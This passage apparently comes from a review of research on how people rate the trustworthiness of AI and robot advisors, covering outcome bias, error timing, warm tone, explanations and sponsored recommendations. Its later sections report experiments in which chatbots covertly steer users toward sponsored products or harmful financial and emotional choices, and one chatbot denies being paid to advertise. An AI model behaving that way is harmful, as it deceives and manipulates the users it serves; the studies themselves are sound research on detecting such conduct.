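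Liking the robot may also affect people's choices. There is little evidence that this is because generally trusting people both follow the robot more and rate it more highly. In *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors*, scores on a questionnaire about trust in people did not predict whether participants followed the robot's first recommendation in any of three datasets. In the 45-building mission, more trusting participants followed the robot slightly less over the whole mission. However, the opinions participants formed about the robot during the mission could still have influenced their later choices.

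### Four explanations

If the effect is real, psychologists have several ways to explain it. The table sets out what each would predict.

| Explanation | What the user does | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental attribution error | Explains a result by the robot's character and overlooks the circumstances | The effect shrinks when the user can see the circumstances, such as a broken camera |
| Outcome bias | Thinks worse of advice because it ended badly | The effect appears even when chance decides the result, and onlookers show it too |
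| Mood as information | Feels bad after failing and mistakes the feeling for an opinion of the robot | Any failure lowers ratings, even one that comes from ignoring good advice, and so does a bad mood with another cause |
| Self-serving attribution | Takes the credit for success and blames the robot for failure | Failure lowers ratings more than success raises them, and onlookers do not show this difference |

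Gurney and colleagues describe their finding as closely related to the fundamental attribution error, which the psychologist Lee Ross described in 1977. That error could explain why a participant would interpret a faulty sensor as a lack of concern. But every participant with the same robot saw the same behaviour, so a habit of reading character into behaviour would affect all of their ratings alike. Any explanation of why the ratings differed must also take the participants' results into account.

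Users' own decisions can affect how they rate the advisor through outcome bias. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) found that people judge the thinking behind a decision as better when the decision turns out well. A participant who has just died in the simulation may therefore see a false "safe" as more careless than a participant who was wearing protective gear would. Outcome bias also fits the case of the stubborn user, since the advice they ignored was good and had no bad result of its own.

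Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore showed in 1983 that people use their mood as information when they judge something else. For example, they rate their whole lives as more satisfying after recalling a pleasant event. Mood explains Study 2 less well, because the stubborn user fails often and should be in a bad mood too. It could still play a part, since needlessly putting on gear is less upsetting than dying. Gurney and colleagues propose testing this directly by giving everyone similar results and changing their moods separately.

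Gurney and colleagues also mention that people may find it more comfortable to blame the robot than themselves. Their regression cannot test this, because it fits a single straight line to both good and bad results. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) provides some evidence from pairs of people who played a game about risk. The partner who had taken the safer position claimed 47% of the credit for a success but accepted only 30% of the blame for a failure. This looks self-serving, but the safer partner could also fairly argue that the other's risk-taking had contributed to the failure. When language models played the game, the safer partner took 43% of the credit and 43% of the blame.

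The evidence that people single out AI advisors for blame is weaker. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) cites earlier work in which people tended to share out responsibility for good outcomes but to hold one party, not consistently the AI, responsible for bad ones. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), responsibility scores for an AI's advice averaged 34.95 when someone had followed it and behaved generously, and 35.74 when someone had followed it and behaved selfishly. Scores for human advice were about two points higher in both cases. These scores concern other people's decisions, so they can't show whether people want to protect their own image.

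### Experiments that assign the outcome

A researcher can rule out differences between careful and careless participants by deciding at random who succeeds. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024), in *The Journey or the Destination*, did this with 82 participants, mostly students, who followed a robot through a virtual landscape to collect supplies. In training, the robot crossed a river by a bridge. In the main mission, it left the planned route and headed for the riverbed, which had apparently dried up. Half of the participants then read that the shortcut had brought them to the destination two minutes early, while the rest read that quicksand had blocked the way and the mission had failed. The team also randomly varied whether the robot gave updates and explained its change of route.

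After the result, participants whose missions succeeded rated the robot's overall trustworthiness 1.6 points higher on a seven-point scale than those whose missions failed. An explanation helped maintain trust when the robot left the route, but it did not reduce the effect of the result.

The effect on competence was the largest. Eta squared, a measure of how much variation an effect accounts for, was 0.358 for the divergence in competence ratings over time, compared with 0.138 for integrity and 0.060 for benevolence. The group that later succeeded had already given higher benevolence ratings before anyone knew the result, presumably by chance in the random assignment, so the final difference overstates the effect of success on benevolence.

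Kox and colleagues show that an outcome can change ratings, which Gurney and colleagues could not show. But the change was not purely outcome bias. The robot had chosen the riverbed, so the quicksand was evidence that it had chosen badly, and a lower competence rating was at least partly reasonable. Participants also had to follow the robot, so they had made no decision of their own to credit or blame it for. A stricter test would give everyone the same advice and the same information about whether it was right, then let chance determine whether a mistake had any consequences.

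The two lines of research also differ on which trait responds most. Benevolence gave the most consistent results in the reconnaissance data but responded least in the riverbed experiment. Kox and colleagues argue that their mission was mainly about how well the robot did its job, so participants had little reason to revise their view of its intentions. The type of harm may also matter, since a false "safe" killed the participant's own character, whereas the failed shortcut meant that other troops would go without supplies. Ratings on items such as "The robot is concerned about my welfare" may change more after the first kind of harm.

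When a language model performs poorly, users can also judge its other qualities more harshly. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found an assistant with a poor record less likeable as well as less reliable. The lower reliability ratings were justified because that assistant did give worse answers. The result therefore does not show how users would rate an assistant whose advice was just as good but turned out badly through bad luck.

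Kim and colleagues' course-planning task comes close to testing whether catching a mistake before it does harm protects the advisor's rating. Mistakes lowered participants' trust in the human adviser and their willingness to use that adviser again. The size of the drop in trust did not differ significantly with how the AI assistant intervened. This hints that people object to the mistake itself and not only to its consequences, although a study can easily miss a difference of this kind.

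### When the mistake happens

An advisor can also make the same number of mistakes at different points in a session. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images and an AI system's verdict on each. Some participants played military operators looking for security risks, and others played moderators protecting children on social media. The system either made no mistakes or wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point in between. A separate group of 117 people had judged which of these false alarms were severe.

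Participants then rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5. Average trust was similar whether the mistake came first (3.11) or last (3.01). Trust was lowest after a severe mistake on the last image, at 2.72, compared with 3.35 after a mild mistake on that image. In the military setting, trust was significantly lower after a severe final mistake than after mild mistakes or none, but the social media setting showed no significant differences.

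These results are stronger evidence for an effect of severity than for an effect of timing. The significant comparisons in the military setting do not include the most direct test of timing, which is between a severe mistake at the end and one at the beginning. When Freel and colleagues left out the participants who had seen no mistakes, the effect of timing was still barely significant (p = 0.047), but the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant (p = 0.08).

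Other research, including work that Schlicker and colleagues draw on, has found that early errors do more damage. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Desai and colleagues in which early drops in a robot's reliability reduced trust more than later ones. The findings may be compatible, because Desai and colleagues measured trust while people were using the robot, and Freel and colleagues asked for one rating at the end. An early mistake can lower trust for much of a session and still matter less by the time the user gives a rating. One participant whose system began with a mistake wrote, "It went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool."

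Giving more weight to recent results makes sense when an advisor is learning or its sensors are wearing out, because its latest answers are then the best guide to how it will perform next. In this experiment, though, the order of the images gave participants no information about the system's accuracy. Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit the extra weight users give to recent results by arranging a system's outputs so that each session ends on a success. The effects of randomly timed mistakes might roughly cancel out across many users, but a deliberate order would push all of their ratings in the same direction.

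## How far do tone, explanations and descriptions move the ratings?

A new description, a warmer manner or an added explanation may change an advisor's ratings even if its answers are no better and its mistakes occur in the same places. Researchers have tested these features by varying them at random while keeping the underlying system or its advice the same.

### One chatbot with three descriptions

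In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked 310 people to talk to an AI mental health companion for about 30 minutes and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. They told one group that the companion cared about the user's well-being, another that it had no motives, and a third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked to a chatbot based on the language model GPT-3, and the other half to a version of ELIZA, a much simpler program from the 1960s that follows fixed rules.

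According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of the people who heard the caring description believed it, compared with 79% for the neutral description and 44% for the manipulative one. Participants who thought the companion had a caring motive also rated it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. That comparison alone would be weak evidence that their belief affected the ratings, since people who had a good conversation might have decided afterwards that the companion cared. But participants randomly assigned to hear the caring description also rated the companion's mental health advice higher.

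So a claim about the chatbot's motives changed judgements of how well it worked. In the experiment by Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, the Chinese label lowered only human-like trust, but participants rated the chatbot before talking to it rather than after half an hour of conversation.

The conversations themselves may have affected the ratings. People who believed that the companion cared wrote to it more positively, and its replies became more positive too. The opposite happened with people who thought it was malicious, and the gap grew as the conversations went on. The three groups therefore received different answers from the same system, and some people who rated it higher may have had a better conversation. The effects were stronger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, which fits this explanation because a language model adapts more to what the user writes. However, people may also find it easier to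 believe that GPT-3 has motives. An experiment in which everyone read the same transcript would help to separate these explanations.

Ruby Liu, one of the study's lead authors, suggests that most people rejected the manipulative description because a warning like this prompts people to form their own opinion. If so, many of them relied on what they saw in the conversation, as a careful user should when a claim is unsupported. Alternatively, people may be slow to suspect software of bad motives. Respondents in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) inferred fewer ulterior motives in an AI system than in a human, even when the researchers had tried to make both seem equally suspect.

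Participants had good reason to believe the description, because it came from the people running the study, who could be expected to know what the chatbot was for. A description is a relevant cue when its source knows the system and has reason to tell the truth about it. A company advertising its own chatbot may know the system but lack a reason to tell the truth. Ratings should respond to a true description. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), showing people the manipulative tactics an AI agent was actually using lowered their ratings of its character more than those of its competence.

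### Caring speech and a humanlike manner

Al-Natour, Benbasat and Cenfetelli (2022), in *Designing Caring and Informative Decision Aids to Increase Trust*, built eight versions of an online skincare advisor and randomly assigned 195 women to them. The advisor recommended products based on answers to 30 multiple-choice questions, some about health conditions and sensitive habits. The versions covered every combination of three features: explaining why the advisor needed each piece of information, explaining how it would use the answer, and expressing feelings, such as by saying it was sorry to hear about a condition.

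Participants rated the advisor before it recommended anything, so the quality of its recommendations could not affect the ratings. For each feature, the table compares the average ratings, on seven-point scales, of the four versions that had it and the four that did not.

| Feature | Difference in "caring" | Difference in "informative" |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing feelings | +0.81 | +0.14 (not significant) |
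| Explaining how it used the answers | +0.50 | +0.31 |
| Explaining why it asked | +0.33 | +0.84 |

Both kinds of explanation made the advisor seem more caring as well as more informative. They also reduced the effect of expressing feelings, which raised the caring score by about 1.2 points when the advisor did not explain how it used the answers, but by only about 0.5 points when it did.

The caring scale is closer to benevolence than to competence or integrity, but it doesn't measure only goodwill. One of its four items is "The decision aid expresses empathy for the customer". An advisor that says it is sorry does express empathy, whatever its purpose, so a participant who agreed with the item was describing its speech correctly. It would be a mistake, though, to infer from that speech that the advisor's recommendations serve the customer.

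Al-Natour and colleagues also estimated how caring and informativeness were related to competence and integrity. The standardised coefficients from caring were 0.40 for both traits, compared with 0.25 and 0.27 from informativeness. If the coefficients from caring are causal, expressing feelings would raise competence and integrity by about a quarter of a point each through its effect on caring. That assumption is doubtful because participants answered all of the questions in one sitting and their competence and integrity ratings correlated at 0.76, so a general liking for the advisor could explain much of the pattern.

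The average competence rating was 5.29, higher than the ratings for caring, informativeness or integrity, although participants had not yet seen a recommendation. They had some evidence of competence, since an advisor that asks sensible questions and explains them well may know its subject. But the researchers did not vary the quality of the recommendations, so the study shows that manner affects the caring score but can't show whether a warm manner would lead users to overlook bad advice.

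It is also hard to change an advisor's tone without changing what it says. In a student thesis, *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, Su asked 227 Americans to read a conversation in which a chatbot advised a woman about either a security alert or wearing a mask. The precise version gave her a numbered list of instructions. The supportive version gave much the same steps but also acknowledged her worries, asked what troubled her most and offered more personal advice.

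The supportive version scored 0.36 points higher (out of 7) on affective trust, which covered whether the chatbot would listen and make the user feel supported (p = 0.044). It scored 0.26 points lower on cognitive trust, which covered its competence and reliability, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.079). The style of the answer explained less than 2% of the variation in either score.

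Su intended the advice to be the same in both versions, but the supportive answers were several times longer and included reasons for some of the steps. The supportive chatbot also asked Anna about her concerns, which is fair evidence that it would "want to listen" to a user, one of the items participants rated. Participants were responding to a real difference in how the chatbot treated her, but not in whose interests it served.

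The higher affective trust probably had little influence on whether people would take the advice. When Su used both kinds of trust to predict how likely participants were to follow it, each extra point of cognitive trust was associated with a 0.63-point increase in likelihood, and each extra point of affective trust with a nonsignificant 0.08-point increase. Affective trust did predict willingness to follow the advice in the low-risk scenarios. A friendlier tone might therefore improve some of a chatbot's ratings but have little effect on whether people rely on it, at least when the stakes are high.

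Warm speech may also work by making an advisor seem more like a person. The Reddit experiment by Mao and colleagues cannot test this, because they did not vary how humanlike the assistant was. They cite earlier work in which social features of an interface raised ratings of benevolence but not of ability or integrity, and other work suggesting that a humanlike design makes trust fall less when a system becomes less reliable. The second finding is more worrying for anyone who uses ratings as feedback, because it means users may give too little weight to a drop in reliability, which is relevant information.

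### Which experiences inform which trait?

Wang and Benbasat (2016), in *Empirical Assessment of Alternative Designs for Enhancing Different Types of Trusting Beliefs*, asked which experiences affect beliefs about each trait. They examined four experiences in a laboratory experiment with online recommendation agents, which are programs that suggest products to shoppers. Three concerned performance and affected only beliefs about competence: how much mental effort the agent seemed to require, how good its advice was, and how far it seemed to restrict the user's way of choosing. The fourth, how transparent the agent seemed, affected beliefs about competence, benevolence and integrity.

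This result is encouraging for trait ratings. An honest program can give poor advice just because it lacks better data, so users are right to lower its competence rating without also accusing it of bad faith. The result contrasts with the benevolence ratings in the reconnaissance missions, perhaps because a poor product suggestion is only a nuisance.

Transparency is harder to interpret because Wang and Benbasat measured how transparent the agent seemed to users. A shopper who already likes an agent may describe it as open, kind and honest without learning anything about how it works. Their earlier study, *Recommendation agents for electronic commerce* (2007), looked at particular kinds of explanation. Explanations of how the agent reached its advice strengthened users' belief in its competence and benevolence. Explanations of why it asked its questions strengthened belief in its benevolence,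 and explanations of the trade-offs between products strengthened belief in its integrity.

Explanations can make software seem kinder, but they are weaker evidence of goodwill from a program than from a person. Taking the time to explain something is often a sign of goodwill in people, because they could have saved the effort. A program can produce an explanation or a warm tone with almost no effort.

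The effect of the rationale in the Reddit experiment is less certain. Some participants saw a panel headed "Why this analysis", which explained why the assistant had produced its comments on a post about COVID-19 vaccines. The estimated effect was largest for benevolence (standardised coefficient 0.147), followed by integrity (0.103) and ability (0.033). The benevolence result was significant before correction for the 12 effects that Mao and colleagues tested (p = 0.021), but not after it (adjusted p = 0.123). The benevolence estimate corresponds to a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between people who saw a rationale and people who did not. That difference would matter if it were real, so the study leaves open whether rationales affect ratings.

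Some participants also failed to notice the panel. About a quarter of those shown the rationale said afterwards that the assistant had not explained its output. This would have diluted any effect the rationale had on those who read it.

### When does an explanation deserve a higher rating?

Explanations are a difficult case because they can be a relevant or an irrelevant cue. When an explanation shows the advisor's reasoning, users can check it and may find a mistake. But if they give a higher score simply because there is an explanation, the developer learns little about the advisor from the score.

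To tell these effects apart, researchers have to vary the advisor's quality as well as the explanation. Suppose that, without explanations, users rate a good advisor at 5.0 and a poor one at 4.5. If adding explanations raises both scores by 0.5, the explanations have made both advisors look better without helping users distinguish them. A poor advisor with explanations would then score the same as a good one without them. If the scores instead change to 5.3 and 3.8, users have learned something from the explanations. An experiment that tested only the good advisor would show a rise in either case, so researchers could not tell which had happened.

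The robot with the faulty camera provides some evidence that explanations can justify a higher rating. Participants made better decisions when the robot explained itself, so part of the rise in its competence rating was justified even though the camera was no better.

*Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents* (Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations designed to express integrity. In the study at Delft University of Technology, 160 participants estimated the calories in 15 dishes from photographs, with an AI assistant's help. For each dish, participants chose one of four answers, saw the assistant's answer and explanation, indicated whether they thought the assistant could do better than them, and decided whose answer to submit. They then learned the correct answer and could adjust a trust meter that ran from 0 to 100 and started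 at 50.

The assistant was right for 11 of the 15 dishes, and its right and wrong answers came in the same order for everyone. In one group, it described its uncertainty and said it cared about honesty. In another, its explanations were about transparency and showed how it reached its decision. In a third, they were about fairness and pointed out possible biases in its data or model. A fourth group received a baseline explanation with none of these themes.

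In the table, the differences in the trust meter come from the coefficients of Mehrotra and colleagues' regression. The last column gives the share of cases in which they classed trust as appropriate, which roughly means that the participant believed in and relied on whichever of the two was better at estimating that dish.

| Theme of the explanation | Trust meter after a wrong answer, compared with baseline | Trust meter after a right answer, compared with baseline | Appropriate trust |
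|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 42% |
| Honesty | +7.8 | +3.2 | 43% |
| Transparency | +0.7 | −0.9 | 41% |
| Fairness | +4.1 | +1.4 | 55% |

Only the honesty explanations raised the trust meter significantly, mainly by reducing the effect of mistakes. The difference they made after a right answer was less than half as large as after a wrong one and could easily be due to chance, since the standard error of the honesty coefficient is 3.2 points. The assistant's accuracy had a larger effect than these explanations. In the baseline group, the meter was about 17 points higher when the assistant followed a wrong answer with a right one than when it made a second mistake.

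Whether it was reasonable to be more lenient with the honest-sounding assistant depends on which part of its explanations users responded to. An accurate statement about uncertainty is relevant to integrity, and a user who was fairly warned has reason to object less to a mistake. But any developer can add a statement that the assistant cares about honesty. One participant in this group remarked that the assistant "mostly talks about being honest", and trusted it after deciding from all the rounds that it was honest. This person seems to have checked the claim against the record, but the experiment included no dishonest or less accurate assistant that made the same claim, so we can't tell whether the check would have worked. The trust meter was also a single scale, so it is unclear whether judgements of integrity changed or only a general impression.

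Transparency did little to improve either measure, possibly because participants found the visual part of these explanations hard to follow. One described the combination of pictures and text as "too much of information for me".

Unlike the honesty explanations, the fairness explanations did not significantly raise the trust meter, but they increased the share of appropriate trust by about 13 percentage points. Some of this gain came from participants acting more consistently with their stated beliefs rather than judging the assistant better. Participants went against their own stated belief and still did well in 33% of cases in the baseline group, compared with 22% in the fairness group. A developer who chose between the two explanations by their trust scores would probably pick honesty, although only fairness made participants' trust appropriate more often.

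## Do ratings fall when an advisor serves someone else's interests?

Benevolence ratings are useful only if users give lower scores to an advisor that works for somebody else. Few researchers have tested this directly by comparing ratings of two advisors that look the same but serve different interests. *The Effect of AI Benevolence on Humans' Trust* (2025), a study of an AI assistant in a video game, notes that earlier work focused mainly on ability and integrity. More experiments have examined advisors that quietly favour a seller, but many measured people's choices or satisfaction rather than how benevolent they thought the advisor was.

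### Shopping advisors that favour the seller

An advisor can recommend the wrong product because it has misjudged the user or because it is promoting something. *The effects of malfunctioning personalized services on users' trust and behaviors* (Chau, Ho and Yao, 2011) tested both problems on a website that offered personalised music downloads. Irrelevant recommendations led to low trust in the advisor's competence and integrity, while biased recommendations led to low trust in its integrity.

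The result for biased recommendations is close to what one would hope for. A biased advisor may know a user's taste well, so bias alone is no reason to rate it as incompetent. By Mayer and colleagues' definitions, favouring the seller is mainly a failure of benevolence, but the paper's abstract mentions no effect on benevolence. However, people who barely distinguish benevolence from integrity, like the participants in Liu and colleagues' study, could express the same suspicion on either scale.

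The result for irrelevant recommendations is less reassuring, because a bad guess is not dishonest. It also differs from Wang and Benbasat's finding that the quality of advice affected only beliefs about competence. Perhaps users felt that a site offering personal recommendations had broken a promise when the music didn't suit them.

Users can object to a bias only if they suspect it. Bo Xiao and Izak Benbasat (2018) studied biased recommendations on shopping sites. According to UBC News' *Personalized online product recommendations may be more deceptive than they seem*, people who searched for a product and then received biased "personalised" recommendations were more confident in their choice but chose a lower-quality product. People who entered no search criteria and saw biased recommendations that the site presented as popular products were more likely to look past the first few pages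 for alternatives. Participants were largely unaware of the bias.

Entering criteria seems to have made people treat the results as an answer to their own request, so they saw less need to keep looking, which was how they could have found the better products. The people who most believed that the recommendations suited them were therefore the least likely to find out if they were wrong. Personalisation is also a poor sign of benevolence, because a seller can use what it knows about a customer's wishes to make its own preferred product sound attractive.

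### Advisors that admit to having sponsors

*Effects of Recommendation Neutrality and Sponsorship Disclosure on Trust vs. Distrust* compared a neutral shopping advisor with one that favoured sponsors' products and disclosed this. In a laboratory experiment in the United States, users trusted the biased advisor less and distrusted it more. A second experiment, in Hong Kong, confirmed the main findings. The difference arose largely because users felt that the biased advisor had violated a "psychological contract", an unwritten understanding of what it owed them.

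Users can evidently lower their trust when they learn whom an advisor serves. But the neutral advisor differed from the biased one in its recommendations as well as in having nothing to disclose, so this comparison doesn't show that a biased advisor loses trust by disclosing its bias. When the same experiments compared biased advisors with and without disclosure, trust rose only if the advisor both disclosed its sponsors and explained its unsponsored recommendations. No combination of disclosure and explanation significantly reduced distrust.

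A laboratory experiment in *Effects of Sponsorship Disclosure on Perceived Integrity of Biased Recommendation Agents* found that disclosing sponsorship could improve a biased advisor's integrity rating. Disclosure made the advisor seem more transparent, and users who thought it more transparent also rated its integrity higher. Among users who already knew that sponsorship was common, disclosure also reduced the feeling that the advisor had violated its contract with them. It did not have this effect on users who knew little about sponsorship, perhaps because they learned of the problem and of the advisor's honesty about it at the same time.

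The higher integrity rating is reasonable, since an advisor that admits to having sponsors is more honest than one that hides them. But the admission is also evidence against its benevolence. A user who considers both should rate the advisor higher on integrity and lower on benevolence, and a single trust score could hide both changes. Companies may therefore lose less trust by disclosing sponsors than they fear, but a good trust score after disclosure would not mean that users consider the advisor loyal.

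### A partner that helps itself

Gene Alarcon's team at the US Air Force Research Laboratory varied benevolence more openly, in a game played for real money. In Alarcon (2021), *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions*, the participant plays a banker who lends a runner between $1 and $7 before each round. The runner promises a return, collects boxes in a virtual maze to earn money, and then pays the banker. The banker can watch the run on a map but can't see how much the runner earned.

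In the third and fourth rounds, the runner lets the banker down. In the ability condition, the runner bumps into buildings and wanders into areas without boxes. In the integrity condition, the runner performs as well as before but breaks the promise and keeps most of the money. In the benevolence condition, the runner collects about as many boxes as before, but mostly red ones, whose earnings only the runner can keep. The banker gets half of the loan back each time, so the conditions differ only in the apparent cause of the loss.

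The team first tried the three conditions online with partners that participants believed were human. Poor performance lowered every rating the most, including benevolence and integrity. Participants judged a clumsy runner less benevolent than one who had spent the round collecting boxes that only the runner could profit from. Some may have thought that a runner who kept hitting buildings was not trying. Alarcon suspects that others had rushed through the training or forgotten what the colours meant, so the team added a reminder.

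In a later study, participants played in person with either a human or a robot. The ability failure again affected judgements of trustworthiness most. The robot's ratings fell more than the human's after the ability and benevolence failures, but not after the integrity failure. When the team repeated the study online, however, the human's overall rating fell more than the robot's.

People lower a robot's rating when it visibly puts itself first, but they penalise it more for performing badly, even when they lose the same amount of money. The larger penalty could be sensible in a general judgement of whether to lend again, because an incapable partner can't do better just by choosing to, but it is harder to defend in a rating of benevolence.

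Alarcon suggests that engineers could soften users' reactions to errors by displaying a system's benevolence. This display would be relevant if it showed something about the system's purpose, such as which boxes it was aiming for. But a kind message after each error would protect a selfish robot's ratings as well as a benevolent one's.

An earlier Air Force project set out to study benevolence directly. Atkinson (2015), in *The role of benevolence in trust of autonomous systems*, reports that the team designed a simulated urban rescue with a social robot to explore when people would care about its benevolence, but the project ended before the trials were complete. In the project's survey, when people said which qualities of an autonomous system mattered to them without a specific situation in mind, their answers poorly predicted what they later chose to delegate.

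### Chatbots with hidden sponsors

A chatbot with a commercial aim can promote its sponsor's products in the same friendly prose it uses for everything else. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that inferred each user's interests from the conversation and mentioned matching products in its answers. They asked 179 Americans to use it for tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter. The six versions used either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, with no advertising, unlabelled advertising, or advertising with a small "Sponsored" link.

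Participants rated the chatbot before the survey mentioned advertising. The GPT-4o version with unlabelled advertising scored highest for credibility, helpfulness, convincingness and relevance, above the version with no advertising. Each version had only about 30 participants, so this order is suggestive at best, but the hidden advertising did not cause the drop in ratings that an advocate for users would want to see.

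One reason is that some participants mistook the advertisers' links for references. One wrote that the chatbot "seemed to pull information from credible sources". Another noticed Coursera and LinkedIn in the answers but assumed the chatbot mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. In the versions with advertising, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising.

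Tang and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade a smaller model's answers on a standard set of conversations, and the answers with advertising scored lower in every category. Advertising can therefore make answers worse in ways that users forgive or miss. Participants did complain about some responses, including a cover letter in which the chatbot had praised a design app on the applicant's behalf.

Attitudes became more negative once the survey asked about advertising. Participants called it manipulative and intrusive, and many worried that sponsors would come before accuracy. The questions partly prompted these answers, since most people would object to hidden advertising in principle. But the answers suggest that the earlier high ratings did not come from users who knew about the advertising and didn't mind it.

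### What five kinds of promotion did to choices

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), a much larger experiment, measured how strongly a hidden commercial aim affects what people choose. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search engine and others talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly marked as sponsored a fifth of the books that each person saw.

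In the table, "detection" is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the system treated sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
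| Chatbot actively promoted them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot promoted them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot promoted them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Much of the chatbot's influence came from how it treated the unsponsored books. It wrote about 67 more words on each sponsored book than on an unsponsored one, and it often attached warnings to the unsponsored books or described them flatly. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did more of this, and when it tied the sponsored books more closely to their tastes. The latter finding fits Xiao and Benbasat's results on personalisation.

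People in all four chatbot groups, including the one whose chatbot carried warnings and labels, rated their experience and satisfaction higher than people who used the search engine. Even the neutral-sounding chatbot scored higher than search, so the result may only mean that people enjoy talking about books. Still, it shows that satisfaction scores can be high when the advisor is working for a sponsor.

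The high scores may have been accurate reports of satisfaction. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they should have been as good on average as the others. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of their book, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. But a reader can enjoy a book that a disloyal advisor recommended, so satisfaction is weak evidence of the advisor's benevolence.

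### Aims that harm the user

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots hidden aims that were against the user's interests. Each of the 233 participants considered three imaginary financial situations, such as choosing a product, or three emotional ones, such as handling a conflict. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated the options before and after talking to the chatbot.

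A neutral chatbot tried to help the user. A second had instructions to covertly steer the user towards a harmful option, and a third had a similar aim plus a list of psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt.

| Situation and chatbot | Shifted to a harmful option | Found the chatbot helpful | Mentioned a hidden motive without prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, neutral | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0% |
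| Financial, hidden aim | 61.4% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Financial, hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional, neutral | 12.8% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Emotional, hidden aim | 42.3% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Emotional, hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, including 35.8% for the neutral chatbot, but the pattern is the same. Sabour and colleagues describe the rates of perceived helpfulness as comparable across the chatbots. That seems too strong for the financial situations, where the rate was almost 19 percentage points lower for the chatbot with tactics than for the neutral one. The difference is in the right direction, but it deserves some caution because, with about 40 people per group, it amounts to roughly seven people.

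The two manipulative chatbots moved people towards harmful options about equally often, but participants rated the one that used persuasive tactics as less helpful in both kinds of situation. In financial situations, more than twice as many people were suspicious of it. If these differences are real, participants were reacting to conspicuous persuasion, which is a relevant cue but an incomplete one, because the chatbot without the tactics did about as much harm.

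In the bookshop experiment, fewer people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot concealed that it was promoting the books than when it promoted them openly. But they still chose one nearly twice as often as people who used the search engine, and only 14.6% reported any bias, compared with 22.3% when the promotion was open.

### Missing the bias or ignoring it

In the terms of the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, low suspicion could be a failure of availability, detection or utilisation (weighting).

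When an advisor's aim is hidden, the first obstacle is availability. Someone who talks to a biased chatbot once can't see how a neutral one would have answered. Users in the bookshop could see the longer descriptions but had no list of sponsored books to compare them with, and an honest advisor might also write an enthusiastic paragraph about one book. Asking the chatbot doesn't always help. For example, one of Tang's participants asked it whether anyone was paying it to advertise, and complained that it had said no.

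Users may not notice a label that discloses advertising. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, about half of the participants shown the "Sponsored" link did not notice it. The GPT-4o version with labelled advertising scored lower than the one with unlabelled advertising on every part of the questionnaire, so the label probably affected some ratings. Even so, participants rated the labelled version as more helpful and credible than the version without advertising.

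In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) told all 528 British participants in advance that a shopping assistant based on GPT-4 acted for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. Participants then questioned the assistant for ten minutes about two novels by Haruki Murakami, one of which it had instructions to favour without lying. Afterwards, 39% did not recognise that it had tried to influence their choice, although they could earn a bonus for answering correctly.

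The other 61% nearly always knew which book the assistant had favoured, but they were still more likely to choose that book. Overall, about 36% of participants would have switched novels if the assistant had argued for the other one. Participants did not necessarily give the assistant's bias too little weight, though it looks that way. The assistant tried to give true reasons, the novels had similar ratings and prices, and a reader can be persuaded by a salesman's facts while remembering that he is a salesman. Werner and colleagues asked participants to rate the novels but not the assistant, so their results cannot show whether the people who noticed also thought less of the assistant.

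Stronger evidence of a weighting problem comes from the bookshop experiment with labels. After choosing, participants learned the purpose of the study and which books were sponsored, and could reconsider whether to keep their book or take the dollar. The share who kept it fell by 5.0 percentage points among people who had seen labels and a warning, almost exactly as much as among those who hadn't. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people had noticed the labels but hadn't applied them to the chatbot's arguments, so they still learned something from the full explanation.

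For ratings, though, failing to notice bias is probably the larger problem. When the chatbot promoted books openly but without labels, most participants reported no bias. Those who did report it were usually right about which books were promoted, as 80.1% of the books they named, on average, were sponsored.

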